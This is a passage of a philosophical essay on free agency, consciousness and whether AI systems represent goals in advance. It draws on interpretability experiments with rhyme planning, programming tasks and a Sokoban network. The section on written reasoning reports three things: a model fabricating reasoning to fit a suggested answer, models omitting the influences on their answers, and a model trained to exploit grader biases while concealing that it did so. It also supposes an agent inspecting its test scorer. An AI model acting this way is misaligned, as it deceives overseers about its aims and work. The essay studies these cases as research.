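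### Might consciousness only be watching?

Brain activity also precedes distal intentions. Vinding and colleagues (2014) asked people to form an intention to press a key, wait about two and a half seconds, and then press it. A distinctive brain signal began about 380 milliseconds before people said they had formed the intention. The delay between intention and key press was much shorter than Ruth's working day, but there is no obvious reason why a longer delay would eliminate the earlier signal.

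Markus Schlosser pressed this point against Mele in 2012. He argued that it may be likely that a conscious plan contributes to what people do, but the evidence is also consistent with unconscious processes producing the plan and being enough to produce the behaviour without it. The conscious agent might then only observe the behaviour and feel responsible for it. Studies in which earlier brain activity predicted what shoppers would buy suggest that this explanation isn't far-fetched.

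In a 2015 reply, Marc Slors granted that the story might fit someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. She may think for a moment, but she only notices an inclination towards vanilla that she already had. He contrasted this with a traveller who decides to take the 10.40 flight after comparing the timetable with her appointments and preferences. She had no intention to take that flight until she made the comparison. Slors thinks that making it took conscious reflection, so consciousness must have contributed to her taking the flight.

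The example shows that the intention was not there all along, but it is less certain that consciousness had to create it. Slors relies on the common view that the function of consciousness is to combine new information of many kinds. As Hatcher noted against Levy, some psychologists deny that only consciousness can do this. Schlosser could say that unconscious processes combined the information and that the traveller became aware of each step as those processes finished it. He would then need some evidence that unconscious processes can manage a task as novel as this one.

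A conscious decision can have prior causes and still cause an action. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last, but only because the ones in between fall too. Likewise, if unconscious brain activity leads to Ruth's conscious decision, and the decision leads to the posting, then the decision is one of the posting's causes. Her decision would play no part only if the brain activity caused the decision and the posting separately, so that the posting would have happened just the same without the decision.

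Experiments on planning come close to testing whether conscious intentions cause behaviour, because researchers changed what people consciously planned and their behaviour changed too. But the instructions may also have changed unconscious processes. To separate the two, researchers would have to give people the same plan without their being aware of it and see whether it worked as well. Research on goal priming gives little reason to be confident that it would, but present evidence doesn't rule it out. For now, it is reasonable to believe that conscious planning makes a difference, though the experiments have not shown how much of its effect depends on the planning being conscious.

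### The climber who lost his grip

Even if further research settled all these doubts in Mele's favour, the causal condition would still be incomplete, because of deviant causal chains. Davidson's climber intends to let go of the rope holding another man, but the intention unnerves him and he drops the man by accident. It would still have been an accident if he had formed the intention more consciously.

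The simplest of the repairs philosophers have proposed is to require that events follow the agent's plan. This deals with another of Davidson's cases, in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The stampede was not part of the man's plan. But the climber may have planned nothing more detailed than opening his hand, so it is hard to say where events departed from his plan.

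Mele and others require instead that the intention directly cause the start of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. But signals travelling down the spinal cord, at least, always come in between. A defender must explain why the movement still counts as an action when those signals cause it, but not when the climber's trembling does. The natural answer is that people normally act by means of the signals, but that uses the idea of acting to explain what acting is.

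In 1979 Christopher Peacocke proposed that in a genuine action, the details of the movement are sensitive to the details of the intention. If Ruth had intended to hold the letter by its corner, her fingers would have closed on the corner. But the climber's nervousness would have opened his whole hand even if he had intended to lift only one finger. A problem for this test is a surgeon who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and decides each time to stimulate her muscles to match. The patient's movements are as sensitive to her intentions as anyone's, but the surgeon seems to be the one making them. Peacocke therefore excluded causal chains that run through another person's choices. This rules out the surgeon case, but it may also rule out a paralysed patient who moves with the help of a loyal assistant, and many people would say that she acts.

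Schlosser's own repair to the theory requires that an intention cause the movement because of what it is an intention to do. But the climber's trembling also depends on what he intends, since an intention to tie his bootlace would not have unnerved him. Schlosser can answer that the intention's content must make the movement an appropriate response, not just trigger it. Intending to let go, for example, makes opening one's hand appropriate. This seems to be the right distinction, but the idea of an "appropriate response" is close to what the theory was meant to explain.

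A further proposal, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, is that an action must be guided while the movement lasts. Ruth corrects her hand if the wind catches the envelope, whereas the climber makes no corrections. This proposal is more attractive for acts that take time than for the goalkeeper's dive. But the anarchic hand's movements are also guided, since it steers the cup successfully. The guidance must therefore be the *agent's*, and the causal theory still has to explain what makes it the agent's.

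Followers of Anscombe avoid these difficulties by making practical knowledge, rather than a prior event, the cause of an action. Defenders of the causal theory can reply that perception has the same problem. If a hammer blow to the head makes someone hallucinate that same hammer, the hammer causes the experience and the experience matches it, but he does not see the hammer. Philosophers have also struggled to say in general what kind of causation seeing requires, but few conclude that seeing a thing has nothing to do with being affected by it.

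### What the causal condition can require

None of the arguments that free agency requires consciousness of a goal depends on a conscious event starting the whole series that leads to a movement. Nobody whose thoughts have causes could meet that condition. Aquinas, for example, holds that a person must be able to weigh the goal of an act to be its master, and a person can do that whatever brought the goal to mind.

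Even the least favourable reading of Libet is compatible with the four conditions as they stand. If an intention to flex arises in the brain 550 milliseconds before the movement and becomes conscious 200 milliseconds before it, the person still has an aim before moving, is conscious of it before moving, and moves because of it. On this reading, the aim was just not conscious from the start. A defender of the claim may still want consciousness to affect the outcome, since it would be puzzling if freedom required something that never made any difference. But consciousness can affect the outcome by giving the person a chance to reconsider, even if the aim began unconsciously.

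A fair requirement would first say that the act must depend on the agent's aim, so that if Ruth had given up the aim of posting her letter, she would not have posted it. Because the climber also meets this condition, the requirement must add that the agent's movements are guided by the aim in the way that Peacocke and Frankfurt describe. If Ruth had meant to use the other slot, her hand would have gone there, and if she had noticed that the envelope had no stamp, she would have put it back in her bag. For very fast acts, we can require this guidance at most until the last moment at which the agent could have done otherwise. The requirement does not decide every case, and the patient with the surgeon remains hard, but it separates Ruth at the postbox from the climber and from Ruth when somebody knocks her elbow.

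Free agency does not require a separate conscious decision for each movement. Libet's students had agreed to flex their wrists from time to time, and they knew they had. If one of them had decided to stop taking part, his wrist would have stayed still. A student's aims did not explain why he moved when he did rather than a second later, but he had no reason to care about the exact timing.

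## Do artificial agents act from goals they represent in advance?

Researchers can read and overwrite the numbers inside an artificial neural network, which lets them test the priority and causal conditions together. They look for a state that represents an outcome before the system acts, change it, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Libet could record activity in his students' brains before they moved, but he could not replace the intention to flex a wrist with a different one and see what the hand did. The network tests don't bear on the consciousness condition, and a machine that met the other three might still not act freely.

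### Four things called a machine's goal

People use "goal" for at least four things in a machine: the reward used in its training, the instruction in a prompt, a plan it writes out, and a state inside the network that represents an outcome.

In reinforcement learning, a program outside the network scores the network's behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, nobody needs to compute this score, or reward, and the network may not represent it at all. The reward explains how the system came to behave as it does, much as years of unlocking a door explain Mele's habit, but that doesn't make the reward one of the system's aims.

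An instruction describes an outcome, but a machine can receive one while something else affects what it does, just as an employee can hear an order without adopting it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move step by step through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

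It is hard to tell from these moves whether getting the key had become a goal or was only a distraction. Arghal and colleagues point out that behaviour alone often can't settle such questions. A system may have the goal of completing a task but fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with a different goal may follow instructions when doing so happens to serve that goal.

When the system writes out a plan, it adds the plan to the text it uses to produce its next words. The plan can then guide its behaviour as the list guides Anscombe's shopper. But a written plan meets the representation condition only if later steps depend on it and we count the text as part of the agent.

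The best candidate for a goal that an artificial agent represents in advance is a state inside its network that helps to bring the outcome about and doesn't just predict it. Even that may not be enough. The position of a thermostat's dial only sets the temperature at which a switch closes, though someone could say that it represents a room at 20 degrees. If the boiler breaks, that setting can't lead the thermostat to shut a window, whereas Ruth's aim of posting her letter can lead her to go round the roadworks or give the letter to her husband.

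Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning and make this flexibility one of three marks of a goal. The state must exist before the action, allow different means in different surroundings, and last while the action goes on. The dial's setting exists in advance and lasts, but it allows only one means.

### The rhyme before the line

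Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer Anthropic, sometimes represents a possible rhyme before it starts a line of verse. One might expect it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, since a language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and its basic training is to predict the next token.

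The researchers first trained a second network, with 30 million "features", to stand in for parts of the model. Many of these features become active for one recognisable idea, such as rabbits. The researchers traced which features contributed to a given word, then strengthened or suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model and looked at what it wrote.

In their main example, the researchers supplied a first line that ended with "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit"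 or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended in "night" instead ended with a meadow's "verdant green".

This is good evidence, on a very small scale, that all three conditions were met. The state represented a word the model had not yet written, it came before the line, and the line depended on it. The words leading up to the new ending also changed to suit it, which makes this case unlike the deviant causal chain in which the climber's intention merely unnerves him.

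The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successes to publish. The stand-in network only approximates the original model, which could cause errors, although changing the original model's output guards against some of them.

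### Other models, other tests

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) complain in *What's the plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, so they tested 23 models whose inner workings are public. They measured how a model's average activity at the end of a first line differed between two rhyme sounds, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single point in a new poem. One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it. The models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly, and Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal, even in quite small models.

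But researchers may change a model's rhyme without changing a goal it had represented in advance. Suppose a poet writes most of a line with no rhyme in mind, then looks back at the line above to find the sound she must match. If someone has altered the last word of that line, her rhyme will change too, even though she had not planned one at the start. In most of these models, the change worked best when the researchers made it at the last word of the first line, where it could have affected the rhyme in this same way.

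Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a particular fact from a network's activity. In the largest models of three families, the probes could identify the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with another rhyme. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the new rhyme, at best 63 percent of the time, based on five pairs of prompts and with a margin of error from 48 to 78 percent. In the largest models of the other two families, the replacement did not change the rhyme, which still depended on the last word of the first line.

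In those two models, information about the rhyme was present at the line break but had almost no effect from that position. An early state can match a later act without causing it, so finding such a state supports at most the priority condition.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if it has an internal state that causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting future output with a probe isn't enough to show this, because a probe could do the same for a program that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which plans nothing. The largest Qwen-3 model they analysed in this way met both requirements in simple sentences. To write that someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", it had to settle on the noun before choosing "an" over "a". Features for accountants were already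 active when it chose the article, and suppressing such features made the correct "an" less likely.

The same models did worse with couplets. They usually began the second line with little planning and, near its end, picked up the rhyme from the first line, like the poet who looks back. Altering the rhyme features changed the final sound about 40 percent of the time in the larger models, but the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones had.

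Maar and colleagues found that lines written for a rhyme tended to lead to it, even when the model completed them without seeing the first line. This test is weaker because it doesn't involve changing the plan to see whether the line changes in the right way. On the stricter tests, a few models seem to plan rhymes in advance some of the time. Planning improved with size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, so the failures of these models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

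### A task in two programming languages

A rhyme word is a rather thin goal, since it is itself a piece of the output. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for a state that stands for a task, whatever words carry it out. They gave a model a list of two to four programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and stopped it just before it started on one of them. They copied the output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, and inserted it into an unfinished program in another programming language. The model then wrote code for the original task in the new language in up to 96 percent of cases. (Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.)

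The same state therefore led to different means in different surroundings, which the thermostat's setting can't do. The state was also present before the code for the task began, since the researchers could get a correct description of the coming task about 90 percent of the time from the indentation at the start of the line, a few tokens earlier.

This type of network can't simply carry a state forward through a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps going back to the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out again what remains. Ruth would be in a similar position if she forgot her errand at every corner and reread it from her hand. She would still have the aim before each turn and turn because of it, so she would still meet the priority and causal conditions.

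The tasks were in the prompt, however, so the experiment shows a model taking up an aim rather than coming up with one. Cutting the 122 heads off from the instructions also left the model's performance largely intact, and performance fell sharply only when 250 were cut off, so other parts of the network can evidently do the same job. Models of this size also don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

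### Pushing boxes

Some game-playing networks learn to play without anyone spelling out the steps. In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers had not built in any model of how moves change the board.

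The researchers used probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the network's activity for that square predicted this far better than probes given only the board. The combined predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. Over time, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. Making the network wait five steps before moving gave it time to improve the routes.

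They then built 200 levels in which the network could walk either a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. The researchers edited its activity to mark the short route as one it would not use and the first step of the long route as one it would. It then walked the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent, depending on which of its three layers they edited. Random edits of similar size produced the long walk about 30 percent of the time and the long push at most 32 percent of the time.

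These edits changed the route but not the destination, since an attempt counted as a success only if the network still solved the level. They are direct evidence that the network represents its *means* in advance and acts because of this representation. The evidence that it represents an end comes from the routes that grow backwards from the targets, the stage of planning that Hartmann thought purposive action required.

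Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found a mechanism for planning ahead in a neural network that plays Sokoban (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Some of the network's channels store future moves, and the connections between them extend a route from either end. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

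Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case for finding plans in a network. This network's activity has the same grid layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from selected examples. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### What written reasoning reveals

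Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and observers often have no other evidence of how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the written reasoning was misleading. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it got by dividing the suggested answer by 5, not by calculating a cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to fit them. In an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model calculated the root and ignored wrong suggestions.

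In the cosine problem, a target came before the reasoning and shaped it, though the reasoning was written as a search for an unknown number. A reader who took the written plan for the model's goal would have missed the goal that explained the result.

Other mistakes in a model's account of itself concern only its method. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the same model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In fact, one pathway had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model was still adding, just as a fielder who gets the physics wrong is still trying to catch the ball.

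In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39 percent of the time. A model can leave out an influence without hiding an aim, just as the shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings. But Maar and colleagues think that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must already have been entertaining that answer before it began to reason.

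Training can also teach a model not to mention a goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to raise its scores by exploiting known biases in the programs that grade answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those biases. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. Suppressing it and related features cut the chance of an unrequested extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

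The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. The main cause was a direct link between recipes and chocolate, which training had reinforced, and the features for the biases contributed only a little. The model seems to have had something like a habit alongside the aim that the habit served. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed its answer to "vegetables".

Written reasoning may still affect what a model does. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their grid-walking model before and after it reasoned. Its activity at first encoded a rough map and plans several moves long, but after reasoning it encoded more about the next move and less about the map and later moves. The reasoning apparently helped to turn a plan into a choice, though probes alone can't show which of these states caused the model's move.

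Investigators of real incidents have to infer aims from records. Suppose the records show that an agent opened the files of the program that was scoring its test. It may have been looking for the answers, or only trying to find out how the scoring worked. Records can help investigators decide between these aims if each would have left different traces. But in the rhyme experiments, researchers changed the supposed aim to see whether the behaviour changed with it, and investigators can't do that with records alone.

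A system may also form a description of its own goals only after it has acted. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) built a program that learned what its goals might be by observing its own actions. They distinguish programs that only interpret themselves as having goals from programs whose goals also shape what they do. Either kind could produce a fluent statement of purpose, so such a statement doesn't show that the goals shape the program's actions.

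### Is this goal-directed agency?

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes five dimensions on which systems can differ: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without a human in between), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). He thinks it is a mistake to ask simply whether a machine is an agent. A chess program may score well on planning and poorly on efficacy, and there need not be an overall score that settles whether it is more of an agent than a cat.

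In its minimal form, goal-directedness requires only that a system tend towards certain states in varied conditions, and that attributing a goal to it help people predict or understand what it does. The system need not represent the goal. Bacteria qualify, so this form is much weaker than the representation condition.

A higher form, which Dung takes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, comes much closer. The system represents how good each outcome would be, represents separately which acts lead to which outcomes, and chooses the act with the highest expected value:

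value of act *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the system does *a*, V(*o*) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Under habitual control, the system instead stores a value for the act itself. If Ruth learned that her sister no longer wanted letters, V would fall and a goal-directed Ruth would stop walking to the postbox at once. If she were acting from habit, she would keep going until enough disappointing trips had lowered the stored value of the walk.

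We need to look inside a system to know whether its control is goal-directed or habitual, because the training method alone doesn't tell us. Researchers often match goal-directed control to model-based learning and habit to model-free learning, but model-free training produced the Sokoban network, which plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's connections encode how each move changes a position.

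As Dung reports, Butlin argues that reinforcement learning makes systems sensitive to instrumental value, because training favours maximising total reward over immediate reward. Butlin also holds that model-based systems act for reasons, since they represent facts that count in favour of an act, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung objects that this is still only goal-directed control. The parts of a person's brain that steer her arm may calculate outcomes too, but she doesn't act for the reasons they compute. He suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Aquinas found something close to this ability missing in the dog that digs for its bone.

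Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that a bacterium keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, while an AI system works towards objectives that people have fixed for it, and it can't learn from the world as it acts. They call its goal-directedness "more apparent than real".

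The complaint about fixed objectives applies better to training rewards and prompts than to the states found in the experiments. Nobody programmed Claude to aim at "rabbit" or chose the Sokoban network's routes. Formosa and colleagues could reply that those states still serve purposes that people imposed. They do, but an employee who posts her manager's envelope also serves a purpose someone else imposed, and she still has the aim of getting it into the box.

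Their bacterium example suggests that they also disagree with Butlin about what makes something an agent. They count the bacterium as an agent because it has a stake in what happens to it, whether or not anything inside it represents an outcome. A language model may represent outcomes internally but have no stake. The representation, priority and causal conditions don't require a stake, or an aim that began with the agent. Ruth's intention met all three even though a hypnotist planted it.

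## Could an artificial agent act freely without being conscious?

Some neural networks represent an outcome before they act, and act differently when researchers change the representation. Nobody has shown that any of them is conscious. If every free agent must be conscious, whatever it is made of, then a network that isn't conscious can't act freely, even if it plans as well as Ruth does. Several philosophers deny that free agents must be conscious, and at least one thinks that existing machines already have a kind of free will.

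### Three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives three conditions for free will and suggests that together they are enough for it, perhaps with some adjustment. The first is intentional agency, the ability to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, which an agent has if there is more than one thing it could do. The third is causal control, which an agent has if its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

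Suppose Ruth asks her household robot to post her letter. Roadworks block the usual road, so the robot takes the canal path. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how things are to be or a ranking of ways they might be. On these definitions, the robot has intentional agency if it represents the road as blocked and the letter as something to be posted, and takes the canal path on that basis. This requirement is close to the representation condition.

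List follows Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in arguing that a system trained only to predict words might still acquire beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. This is a reply to critics who sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", which put words together by statistics and believe nothing. Whether a particular system has beliefs is then mostly a question for experiment. List mentions Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), who found that language models represent places and dates in much the same way however the prompt is worded.

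The robot's intention to take the canal path makes the difference to its action if the robot would not have taken the path without that intention, and would still have taken it with that intention in other similar circumstances. The exact pattern of voltages in its processor does not make the difference, because if one voltage had been slightly different, the robot would still have intended to take the path and would still have taken it. So the intention explains the robot's action better than the exact voltages do.

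Alternative possibilities seem harder for a computer to have, because the state of a deterministic program fixes what it does next. List answers that "possible" means different things at different levels of description. When we describe the robot as an agent, we say what it believes and wants, and many circuit states fit that description. If some of those states would lead it along the canal and others over a footbridge, both routes are possible given what it believes and wants, although only one is possible given the exact state of its circuits. List thinks possibility at the level of the agent matters for free will, rather than possibility at the level of the circuits.

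An incompatibilist will object that the footbridge seems open to the robot only because the description leaves things out. This kind of openness is also very common. A rough description of today's weather leaves open whether it will rain tomorrow, but the weather has no choice about it. List can agree, because he attributes choice to a system only if the best explanation of it treats it as an agent that chooses. But then whether the robot has a choice depends almost entirely on which explanation of it is best.

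List sets a fairly high standard for free will. A thermostat doesn't have it, and neither does a chess computer, because an engineer can explain either one just as well without referring to choice, as a mechanism that turns each input into one output. We can hardly explain what people do without referring to choice, and List thinks the same could be true of a sufficiently complex machine. He treats a good explanation that refers to choice as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. A machine's freedom therefore doesn't depend on how clever its engineers are.

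List leaves consciousness out of his conditions because he thinks an observer can establish from outside whether something has free will, whereas an experience exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. A philosophical zombie would meet all three. A being that had experiences but never chose or controlled anything would be conscious without being free. List accepts that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did, but he prefers not to build that requirement into his definitions. So anyone who disagrees with him about consciousness has to argue about whether agency requires it, and he doesn't try to settle that question.

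List's conditions also require less than many people mean by acting freely. The clerk whom a robber forces to open a safe seems to meet all of them, since he has a goal, could refuse, and opens the safe because he intends to. Similarly, List thinks Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other, could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values. The conditions therefore describe beings who are able to choose, but who may still not act freely on a particular occasion. List also thinks it plausible that great apes have free will, whereas Aquinas would say that an ape, like a dog, can't weigh its ends. A machine could meet List's conditions without being master of its acts in Aquinas's sense.

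Companies may already be agents that have free will without being conscious. List has argued elsewhere that a suitably organised group can have goals of its own, choose between options and control what it does, even though the group itself has no conscious experience. But companies are made up of conscious people, so they can't show that an agent could have free will with no consciousness anywhere in it.

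### A game player and a drone

In a 2025 paper in *AI and Ethics*, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied conditions like these to agents built on language models. Such an agent combines a language model with memory and components for planning and acting, so it can set its own goals, divide them into steps and change tactics when something goes wrong. His two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. The paper's abstract is in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*.

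Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what either agent does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have "functional free will", meaning that observers must assume free will to understand and predict them. He says this implies neither consciousness nor what he calls physical free will, in which an agent's intentions alter the physical chain of causes. List would drop the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser form of free will. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no fuller, physical form of it.

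Spitenik can't be evidence about existing machines, since its behaviour is whatever its inventor says it is. Voyager is a real system, but its behaviour may not reveal which goals it has, just as the moves of Arghal and colleagues' grid-walking model didn't reveal its goals. Martela's method therefore seems better for finding out whether something is an agent than for identifying its goals. The causal condition requires the agent to act because of a particular goal, so it isn't enough that we can't explain the agent's behaviour without mentioning some goal or other.

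### Does deliberation require consciousness?

In 2009, Kenneth Himma gave a well-known argument that moral agents must be conscious. As Formosa and colleagues explain it, he holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely by deliberating rationally. It must also know enough about moral concepts and principles to recognise what morality requires, such as not stealing. A bear that takes food from campers is conscious and has a goal, but nobody thinks it deserves blame, because it can't recognise a moral requirement. Himma thinks that free choice and moral understanding both require consciousness.

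Only his claim about deliberation bears directly on freedom, since someone might choose freely between two kinds of ice cream without knowing anything about morality. If that claim is right, the consequences are serious, because in Aquinas's argument mastery of an act depends on the power to deliberate about it. A machine that could not deliberate would therefore not be master of anything it did.

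Whether he is right depends on what deliberating involves. A route planner compares two roads and picks the shorter one, and few people would call that deliberation. The lack of any experience of considering the roads might explain why, but the planner also can't assess whether the journey is worth making or recognize that the shorter road goes past a house its user wants to avoid. If it could do these things in situations its designers had not foreseen, we would have much less reason to deny that it was deliberating.

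Formosa and colleagues illustrate the difference with toasters. A toaster may have a light that warns people when it is hot, because its designers wanted to prevent burns. An imagined toaster could instead turn on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. They think even this toaster could do too little to count as a moral agent. But a system that identified what mattered morally in many unfamiliar situations, and weighed conflicting principles, might be a moral agent to a limited degree without being conscious. They leave open whether such a system would really be deliberating or only doing sophisticated pattern matching.

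Bayne's master argument relies on the premise that only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination. If that premise held for every architecture, the argument would support Himma, because a machine without consciousness would have no volitions. Something inside Ruth's robot might steer it towards the postbox, but the goal would belong to a part of the robot, as an anarchic hand's goal belongs to a part of the patient. List would have to accept that the robot was not free, because it would not be an intentional agent.

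However, the same premise would imply that some machines are conscious. Suppose the robot's aim of posting the letter leads it to put off another errand, and it gives up the aim on hearing that Ruth's sister has moved. The aim would then be contributing to central coordination, so by Bayne's premise it would have to be conscious. A critic of machine freedom who accepts the premise therefore can't say that the robot behaves like this without being conscious. So even if the premise holds for every architecture, it implies only that any machine with volitions of its own must have experiences, not that machines are unfree.

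### A robot without feelings

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks readers to imagine that they can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still be a moral agent, by which she means, roughly, something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Philosophers who had already played down the importance of consciousness, such as Arpaly and Sher, mostly argued that a person can be responsible for a particular act without being aware of certain facts about it. Semler, however, claims that a moral agent need never have experienced anything.

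She discusses four capacities a moral agent needs: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and she argues that people can have any of these without feeling it. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it.

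Semler argues that a robot that had never been in pain could still know its obligations, although moral concepts may seem to need feelings more than beliefs do. The robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that those in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. Semler points out that people also think about other people's pain from the outside. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can properly grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind person who identifies colours with a device that measures light but can't grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and that it would be far too strict to say she has no concept of red.

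Neither responding to moral reasons nor understanding them seems to require experience. To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an act, and be able to change its decision in response. Semler imagines Aleks, who can go home by a quick route that would injure a bystander or by a slower one that would hurt nobody. A robot in his position could register the injury, treat it as a reason against the quick route and take the slower one. Carissa Véliz holds that an agent must also feel the pull of a reason. Semler answers that people often do the right thing when they feel nothing, or when their feelings pull them the other way. For understanding, Semler uses Alison Hills's test, which says that people understand why something is so if, for example, they can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

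The weakness in Semler's argument is that the beliefs and desires in her examples belong to conscious people. The teacher doesn't feel her desire for a marker, but presumably she enjoys teaching or would be sorry to do it badly. Semler traces the desire back to a wish to share knowledge and says that the teacher need not feel that either. This is plausible for each desire on its own, but it doesn't follow that a creature could have desires if it felt none of them, just as any runner might win a race although they can't all win it. Semler can appeal to zombies, who by definition use concepts just as people do, but Véliz thinks that zombies are not moral agents. A critic who agrees with Véliz still has to say what zombies lack and why it matters.

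To be a moral agent, Semler's robot has to do some things that a free agent need not do. A toddler, for example, has no moral concepts, so on Semler's view she isn't a moral agent, but she may still choose freely between two toys. If responsibility requires free will, as List believes, and the robot could be responsible for its acts without experiencing anything, then it could also be free without experiencing anything. A defender of the consciousness condition can reply that the robot could not be responsible because it would not be free. But if Semler is right that the robot can act for reasons and understand them, the defender can't call it unfree for lacking those abilities.

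### What people think about robots

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, complain that philosophers and scientists usually take a connection between consciousness and free will for granted. Like Woodward, they ask whether consciousness is essential to free will or only accompanies it in human beings, who may happen to need consciousness for some other capacity, such as reasoning. If it only accompanies free will, a robot that reasoned without consciousness could be free.

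They think consciousness is essential because a free agent must care about what it chooses. On their view, nothing can really matter to an agent that can't feel joy when things go well or disappointment when they don't. A robot without feelings might evaluate its options and behave exactly as people do, but it would not care which option it took.

Joshua Shepherd had already asked people about such robots in 2015. In his study, a humanoid robot named Sal finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to call Sal free and responsible if they had read that the robots were conscious, but not if they had read that the robots were not conscious. However, Shepherd also told the second group that the robots did not consciously deliberate, and some people may have concluded that the robots did not deliberate at all.

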